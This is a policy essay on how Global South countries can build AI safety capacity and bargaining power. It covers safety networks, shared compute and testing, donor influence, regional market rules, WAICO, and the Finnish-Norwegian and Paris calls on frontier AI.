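Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said many governments in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. Digital Futures Lab helped found the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which speakers at its launch in New Delhi in February 2026 called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The other founders include research groups at a university in Madras and in Rio de Janeiro. For its first year, the network planned to work on tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and AI for health workers.

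A small national team could use the tests and buying guidance almost immediately. The network's researchers also work closer to clinics and courts than the large institutes do, so they are more likely to notice a phrase such as "thrown away water". But the researchers can't order a company to open a model for inspection or tell a hospital to stop using one, so governments would have to act on their findings.

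A separate UN-backed network links national training centres. By February, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six are African (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five are Asian (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* later put the total at more than 20. Each centre uses a shared sheet to list the help it can offer, and the network is writing blueprints for countries that want to set up a centre.

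Its best-documented result is a Saudi course for women, which about 6,000 people from 86 countries finished in a year. The organisers report that 89% of participants completed it, but 29,000 had registered, so that figure presumably excludes the many who hadn't started or were still taking the course. The 26-hour course ends with an introductory Microsoft exam. It may help an official understand what a supplier is selling, but someone who has to test a model or restore a hacked payment system needs months of practice.

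Kenya has gone furthest among Africa's poorer countries in joining the institutes that test frontier models. It was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, calls it the only member from the Global South. Singapore, also a member, counts as a developing country in some UN groupings but is richer than Britain. Membership let Kenya take part in the joint test, which may be why Kiswahili was one of the ten languages. Membership doesn't oblige Kenya to represent Malawi, where most people speak other languages. Of the 11 jurisdictions that the Delhi researchers compared, only four are middle-income (India, Brazil, Kenya and China) and none is low-income.

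Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua reports). A server with eight of the best chips costs very roughly $400,000 and can run a large open-weight model. If ten national teams each needed one for a tenth of the time, buying their own would cost $4 million in total, and the servers would be idle on most days. Two shared servers could do the same work for $800,000.

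The pool would be much less useful as insurance, because if the US government cut off a whole region from a closed model, all ten countries would want the two servers at once. They would have to either buy more servers or agree beforehand that hospitals and payment systems get priority.

The members could put the pool almost anywhere in the region. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power differs between them by only 12–20%, mainly because chips cost about the same everywhere. So reliable contracts and stable rules matter more than cheap electricity. Governments that hope to pay for a data centre by selling its spare capacity abroad are therefore taking a risk, since small differences in trust or financing can cancel out the savings from cheap power.

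The proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would pay for skills, data, computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. In a February speech published by the United Nations, Guterres set a target of $3 billion. The fund was still a proposal in November, and no total for pledges seems to be public. If a 12-person team cost $900,000 a year everywhere, $3 billion would fund one in each of the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries for about 25 years. Funding the teams for several years would therefore leave most of the money for other uses.

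Donors have offered money for AI outside the fund. The Gates Foundation alone pledged US$1 billion in September to widen access, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a regional initiative, AI 10 Billion, in February. In October they were still moving it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

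### Whether the money should go elsewhere

A government short of money may have better uses for it than AI. In many developing economies, wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending, according to DT Next's *Two speed AI*. The rest has to pay for medicines, roads and power lines. Power cuts are still routine for most firms in Sub-Saharan Africa, and an AI strategy won't help firms when they have no electricity to run their computers.

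Grigorian (2026) makes a more precise version of this objection in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, so governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policies. They also often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. A tax break for a data centre, for instance, may not appear in the budget as spending. Grigorian thinks governments can still gain a lot by governing better and making it easier for businesses to adopt AI.

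This argument is strong against subsidising a national frontier model or a large data centre, but weaker against a small team that helps ministries choose and use AI safely, because adoption depends partly on knowing which products work. Chia and Ohlenburg (2026), in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, report that public bodies in low- and middle-income countries spend an average of 13% of GDP on goods and services. In an economy of $15 billion, that is nearly $2 billion a year. If AI products made up 1% of that spending, the team would pay for itself by getting the government about 5% better value from them.

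The team is harder to justify if the government buys almost no AI. If a good malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, which is close to GiveWell's estimates for the best ones, the team's $900,000 could instead save 180 people a year. Nobody has evidence that the team would prevent harm on a similar scale. A country with few digital services might therefore start with the five people who protect payments and power, since criminals may attack those systems whether or not the government uses AI.

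The 12 people may be harder to find than the money. An engineer who joins the AI team may leave a vacancy at the electricity company that no donor can fill quickly. This shortage is a better reason for countries to share experts than to do without them.

### Donors and the choice of what to test

Whoever funds a team can influence its work. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several ways to raise and spend the Global Fund's money, including bonds backed by future donations, debt relief for countries that promise to invest in AI capacity, and performance-based grants, which a country receives only when it achieves results it agreed with the donor in advance.

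Grants that pay for results make it harder to waste money, but they favour results that are easy to count. If a donor pays for each official who passes an exam, the country will train many officials, but it will get nothing for the week its testers spent discovering that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice in Chichewa. A donor that sells the chatbot might also not want testers to discover this.

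That conflict is plausible, since Microsoft offered the Global South AI Safety Research Network investment in infrastructure and the Saudi course ends with a Microsoft exam. The company may have good motives, and a poor country would be foolish to refuse free help on principle. But testers shouldn't need a developer's approval to publish results about its products, and they can't easily criticise a company that could end their funding next year. Contributions to a common fund, committed for five years or more, would give them more independence than gifts from individual companies, particularly if poorer countries held a majority on the fund's board.

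Governments can also copy foreign priorities without any pressure from donors. The Next Web (2026) reports that the UN Scientific Panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, few of which had been tested for effectiveness. A ministry with two lawyers could spend a year adapting one of these frameworks and still have nobody to respond when a bank's systems failed.

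### When to share a team with neighbours

Medicine regulators in southern Africa have shared scarce experts since 2013, through a scheme named ZaZiBoNa after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. The experts assess a new medicine together, and each country then decides for itself whether to allow it. A similar scheme would suit AI products when several countries are considering the same one and can wait a few weeks for an answer.

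Suppose a thorough test of a foreign model costs $300,000, and checking how it works in one country's clinics costs another $30,000. Ten countries working separately would spend $3.3 million, while a shared test and ten local checks would cost $600,000. The saving is greatest where neighbours share languages, and shrinks if the countries need ten different translations. People speak Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, so all three could use the same nurses' questions.

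A developer may also ignore a request for test results from Malawi but answer one from a body that advises 15 governments. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a diplomats' meeting, says that developing countries also have less work to do if countries recognise each other's rules, because a product that has passed a check in one country need not repeat it in the next.

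A regional body is too slow for emergencies. If an attacker is emptying accounts in Lusaka, someone in Zambia needs the authority to disconnect the payment system within minutes, without waiting for a regional committee. Governments may also refuse to tell their neighbours where their power grids are weak. A large member such as Nigeria or South Africa could steer the shared budget towards its own languages and industries, leaving a smaller country with the same complaint it had about donors.

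Very small states have the strongest case for sharing. A 12-person team would cost Malawi about four cents per person each year and Barbados about three dollars. Barbados could afford that, but it would struggle to find and keep 12 specialists. The Caribbean Community, a group of mostly small states, could employ the testers and run the incident desk for all its members. Barbados would still need three or four people at home who could read the testers' reports, disconnect a service and run the emergency plan.

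## What bargaining power outside countries have

A shared Caribbean team might find that a model misunderstands Barbadian speech, but it couldn't make the developer fix the problem. Developers and their governments are more likely to do what outside countries want if they gain by agreeing or lose something by refusing.

How much a country can get depends largely on what each side would have if they failed to agree. Suppose a foreign model would save a ministry $10 million a year and cost its developer $1 million a year to run. If the ministry has no alternative and the two sides split the gain evenly, the ministry pays $5.5 million. Now suppose an open-weight model would leave the ministry $8 million better off after all costs. After running costs, the closed model is worth only $1 million more than that alternative, so an even split gives a price of $1.5 million. The ministry pays $4 million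 a year less, even though it doesn't use the open-weight model. A good alternative also helps a country that wants tests, notice or compensation.

### A regional market that requires testing

Every government can decide what its hospitals buy and what companies may sell to its banks. Suppose 15 fairly poor countries agree that no developer may sell a model to public bodies, banks or phone companies until the group's own testers have tried it in the main local languages and the developer has repaired the dangerous faults. The table compares the whole bloc with one small member trying this alone. (The figures are invented.)

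| | One small member | Whole bloc |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 million | 300 million |
| Developer's sales per year | $3 million | $450 million |
| Profit before testing | $1.2 million | $180 million |
| Cost of tests and repairs | $10 million | $10 million |
| Profit from staying | −$8.8 million | $170 million |

The developer would leave the small country and stay in the bloc. Testing costs about the same in both, because the engineers do nearly the same work for two million customers as for 300 million. A country with similar customers would need about 17 million people for the developer to break even. Even if ten other regions copied the rule at the same cost, complying with the bloc's rule would leave the developer $70 million a year better off.

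The bloc has to stay together, though. If one member admitted untested models, companies in the other 14 could buy them through an office there. The threat to exclude a developer also has to be believable. Users normally get more from a model than they pay for it, so they might lose more than the developer would if the developer left. The bloc has a much stronger position if a rival developer accepts the tests, or if an open-weight model is nearly as good.

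In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy is a large, rich market, and it was applying European Union law that other members could have enforced too. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, mention the "Brussels Effect", where companies and governments elsewhere follow EU rules because the EU market is so valuable.

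The developer's government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Having 40 million rich customers did not protect Canada, so a poor bloc that depends on American aid and exports to the United States would have to be careful. A safety-testing rule that applied equally to Chinese models would be harder to portray as an attack on American companies.

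This kind of power could shrink as AI advances, because people who lose their wages to it buy less and pay less tax. If sales to the bloc fell by 95%, the developer's profit there would no longer cover the cost of the tests.

### Minerals, land and electricity

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled. But the country went without most of its cobalt income for months, and high prices encourage battery makers to use cobalt-free designs. Cobalt also matters much more for batteries than for AI chips.

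China got more from its minerals that year because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Its export restrictions helped bring the United States to a truce in which both sides suspended some of their controls. So the country that refines a mineral often has more bargaining power than the one that mines it. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to get refineries built at home. It succeeded, although Chinese companies own many of the refineries and much of the electricity they use comes from coal.

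Countries with spare land and electricity can bargain over data centres, but usually not for much. Lokshin found that computing costs nearly the same everywhere, so a host that asks for a lot may lose the investment. Hosts normally gain power once a foreign company has built something it can't move, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". Data centres are a partial exception, because their owners have to replace the chips every few years and can let a site run down if the host raises its demands. So a government should ask for what it wants, such as 2% of the computing time for its universities, before construction starts. It also has to weigh what it gains against the electricity that homes and factories will go without.

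Minerals and energy should keep their value better than labour because robots and data centres need both, although AI may help chemists find substitutes for some minerals.

Some countries can offer political support as well. The United States relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Emirates also has money and energy to invest, whereas Malawi has little money, energy or political support to offer.

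### Votes

Malawi's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States or China. Casting a vote takes few resources, though a donor may punish a vote it dislikes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average when the country holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. This suggests that powerful states value poor countries' votes and can use aid to buy them.

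A country's UN vote can keep its value even if AI makes labour less valuable, as long as the leading centres care what the UN decides. The American government already cares less than most, while China cares more. According to India's World, Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thinks Beijing wants the Global South to support its state-centred vision of technology while Washington withdraws from international rule-making. A government that wants something from China could therefore ask for it before an important vote, but this is a poor way to choose rules for AI.

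### Four strategies in the Global South

Joint action could make all of these levers stronger, but countries outside the leading centres want different things. Cai and Guan sort those in the Global South by what they can do and what they want:

- Development first: most African Union members want AI mainly for growth and public services.
- Rule balancing: the South-East Asian countries in ASEAN draw on outside rules but soften them through voluntary regional guidelines.
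- Sovereignty: India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want their own technology and rules.
- Reliance on outsiders: Pacific and Caribbean island states work through regional and UN bodies and depend heavily on rules written elsewhere.

The two authors work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and their centre published the report for the conference where China launched its new AI organisation. They conclude that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", which suits the Chinese government because it is offering training and models. They are right that a seat is little use without staff, but a country that gets all its staff training and models from one supplier may find it hard to vote against that supplier.

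Their main prediction, which is less convenient for Beijing, is that the Global South is unlikely to become a united "third pole" soon. They expect loose cooperation on particular subjects instead, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. This is plausible, since India can bargain alone and has little reason to let a bloc of smaller countries limit its choices. Most African countries would gain more from a common market rule, but those that put development first may dislike the delay it would cause. Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, expressed this view in Shanghai in July, saying "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). A bloc could address this worry by testing only products that can do serious harm, such as health chatbots, and setting a deadline for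 each test.

### What the United States and China offer

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and the government can help with loans and guarantees. A buyer gets some of the strongest models and perhaps cheap finance. In return, the buyer has to follow American export controls. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

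In the 2026 Straits Times opinion article *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Zenobia Chan warns that American systems can tie users to private clouds and to regulatory decisions made in the United States. The withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that this risk is real.

The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), which favours the American side, also describes a September statement by G20 innovation ministers as the start of an answer to China. The statement supports innovation and worker training. Chinese ministers agreed to it too, so it hardly gives poorer countries an alternative to China.

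China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models. President Xi has also promised training for officials, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, asked three experts outside government what China wants in return. They named support for its positions at the UN, customers for its technology, and wider acceptance of state control over information. Michael Caster, of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, was the most worried about the last of these.

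Veronika Blablová, another of the experts, thinks norms may spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. She also notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. A health ministry with enough staff could test for this and add its own safeguards.

China's offer may not last in its present form. The economist Alicia García Herrero points out that Chinese developers can't charge much for models that anyone can run, so they may lack the money to keep up. If they stopped releasing their best models, the ministry in the earlier example would lose its good alternative and might pay several times more for the American model.

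Poorer countries don't have to choose between American and Chinese technology, and Chan expects many South-East Asian governments to combine the two. This gives them bargaining power only if they can switch suppliers. A ministry that runs its tax system on one supplier's technology and its clinics on the other's depends on both, but it would have some power over each if it could move either system within a month.

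### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Besides China, they included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

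Eight more countries soon joined, including Viet Nam, Tanzania and the small Caribbean state of Dominica, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The 37 countries have roughly two-fifths of the world's people, and China alone has more than two-fifths of that total. A Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC puts the 37 countries' share higher, at nearly half. The list does not include India, the United States or any other G7 country.

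Signing doesn't make a country a full member, because it still has to ratify the agreement. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, explains the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras in an August article. Magliveras (2026) describes its main rules:

- All members sit on a council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend.
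- Members pay according to a scale that puts the least developed countries in a class of their own. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the council approves.
- Any country may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

If all 37 countries ratified and only 25 attended, 17 votes would be enough. China has one vote like every other member, so poorer members could outvote it, but they may hesitate to annoy the country that hosts the headquarters and supplies much of the technology.

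The organisation's functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source AI. It deals only with civilian uses. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding rules, but none of the functions he lists lets it inspect a Chinese developer's model or order changes to it. Members would get more from it if they used their majority to ask for safety tests in their own languages and notice before Chinese developers stopped releasing open models.

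Blablová thinks that so far it mostly puts a common label on things China was already doing with individual countries. Asia Times thinks the invitation is worth accepting, but says what matters now is whether the promises are kept. Membership costs little and a country can leave, so a poor government has few reasons to refuse unless it expects the United States to punish it for joining.

### Coalitions led by richer countries

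The leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models on 21 September 2026. The signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Germany, Canada and Singapore, and also Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, but no low-income country. They asked for three things, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

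1. Companies should have to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them.
2. Governments should share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

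Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed the agreement in Shanghai, so the two groups are not rival camps. A government can accept training from China and still want outsiders to test American and Chinese models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sierra Leone was the only poor country listed. allAfrica reports that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later.

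The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting models down. All the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard form. This may be the most useful part for poorer countries, because a small testing team in Malawi, for example, could use the results for free. But according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc adds that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

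Macron's suggested remedy, in his message to Bridgetown, was to make acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access. The nine governments on the first list represent roughly an eighth of the world economy, so no large developer could easily ignore them. Poorer countries would benefit from some of the safety work without risking their own trade. They would still have to pay for tests in Chichewa or Kiswahili, which French regulators have little reason to require.

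Richer and poorer outside countries both want incident reports, independent tests and some protection if a supplier cuts them off. Nordic and Baltic ministers, for example, adopted a joint statement about relying too heavily on a few digital providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

Their interests differ more over money. Under the Finnish and Norwegian text, action on risks must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but the text does not specify how much money is needed or who would pay. The Paris text has no commitment on cheaper access or profit-sharing. France and Canada also have their own AI companies, which may gain if strict testing rules make customers trust their products or keep out cheaper rivals.

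The Paris signatories recognise that laws should settle who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders. This is close to what Barbados wants. But a $13 million bank theft might not count as large-scale, and passing such a law is much harder than recognising the need for it.

Open-weight models could also divide the two groups. The Paris signatories want to deal with the removal of safeguards from open models while keeping the models' benefits. If richer countries later decided that strong open models were too dangerous, poorer ones would lose their best alternative to American suppliers. They might reasonably accept losing a model that could help design a virus, but they could ask for guaranteed access to something else in return.

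### Whether justice matters without power

Realists in international relations would say that only the levers matter. In 416 BC, according to Thucydides, Athenian envoys told the small island of Melos that questions of justice arise only between equals in power. When the Melians refused to submit, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved everyone else. A modern version of the argument runs like this:

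1. No world government can make a strong state treat a weak one fairly.
2. Strong states fear each other, so they put their own security first.
3. They therefore share power or wealth only when it serves them.
4. So telling them what fairness requires will not change what they do.

Even if all four steps were true, they would not show that the strong owe the weak nothing. A thief still wrongs a shopkeeper in a town without police. The argument is often right as a prediction, and the export controls and the absence of some countries from the list of Paris signatories both fit it.

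But strong states sometimes act against their interests. Britain spent about 60 years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, and the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the effort cost it nearly 2% of national income a year. Religious campaigners in Britain, who had votes and influence, did much to bring the effort about. People in poorer countries can help persuade American voters, even though they can't vote in American elections themselves.

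Moral arguments also work better alongside a practical alternative. In 1998 dozens of drug companies sued to stop a South African law that could bring in cheaper medicines. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a year's HIV treatment for $350, when the usual price was over $10,000. The companies dropped the lawsuit that April after worldwide protests. The protests had made them look cruel, and Cipla's offer made it hard for them to claim that they had no choice. Open-weight models could help campaigners for fairer access to AI in the same way.

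The argument from legitimacy is that rules are easier to enforce when people think they are fair. Suppose a dangerous AI agent is running on a rented server in Lusaka, and American officials need Zambian police to find the server and shut it down, perhaps in the middle of the night. Zambia is more likely to have trained people and a working agreement ready if its government helped to write the rules and benefited from them. Threats might secure its cooperation once, but they are a poor way to get honest monthly incident reports.

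In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that countries struggle to constrain AI on their own, yet none can escape its effects. Adan warns that dangerous systems will spread, which would make this problem more pressing. If training a model of a given ability became three times cheaper each year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $37 million in three years, and rules would need support almost everywhere.

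This gives poorer countries some power, but it would be wrong for them to use it to threaten to shelter dangerous developers, because their own people would be among the victims. They can fairly say that they will do their part in enforcing the rules, and that to do so they need money, staff and a chance to be heard.

Superintelligence might remove even this need for cooperation. A state that controlled it could perhaps find and stop dangerous projects anywhere by itself, and by then it might not need foreign workers or customers either. Outside countries therefore have good reason to bargain early and to ask for things that others can't easily take back. Trained engineers, downloaded models and shares already held by a trustee are worth more to them than promises of help after superintelligence arrives.
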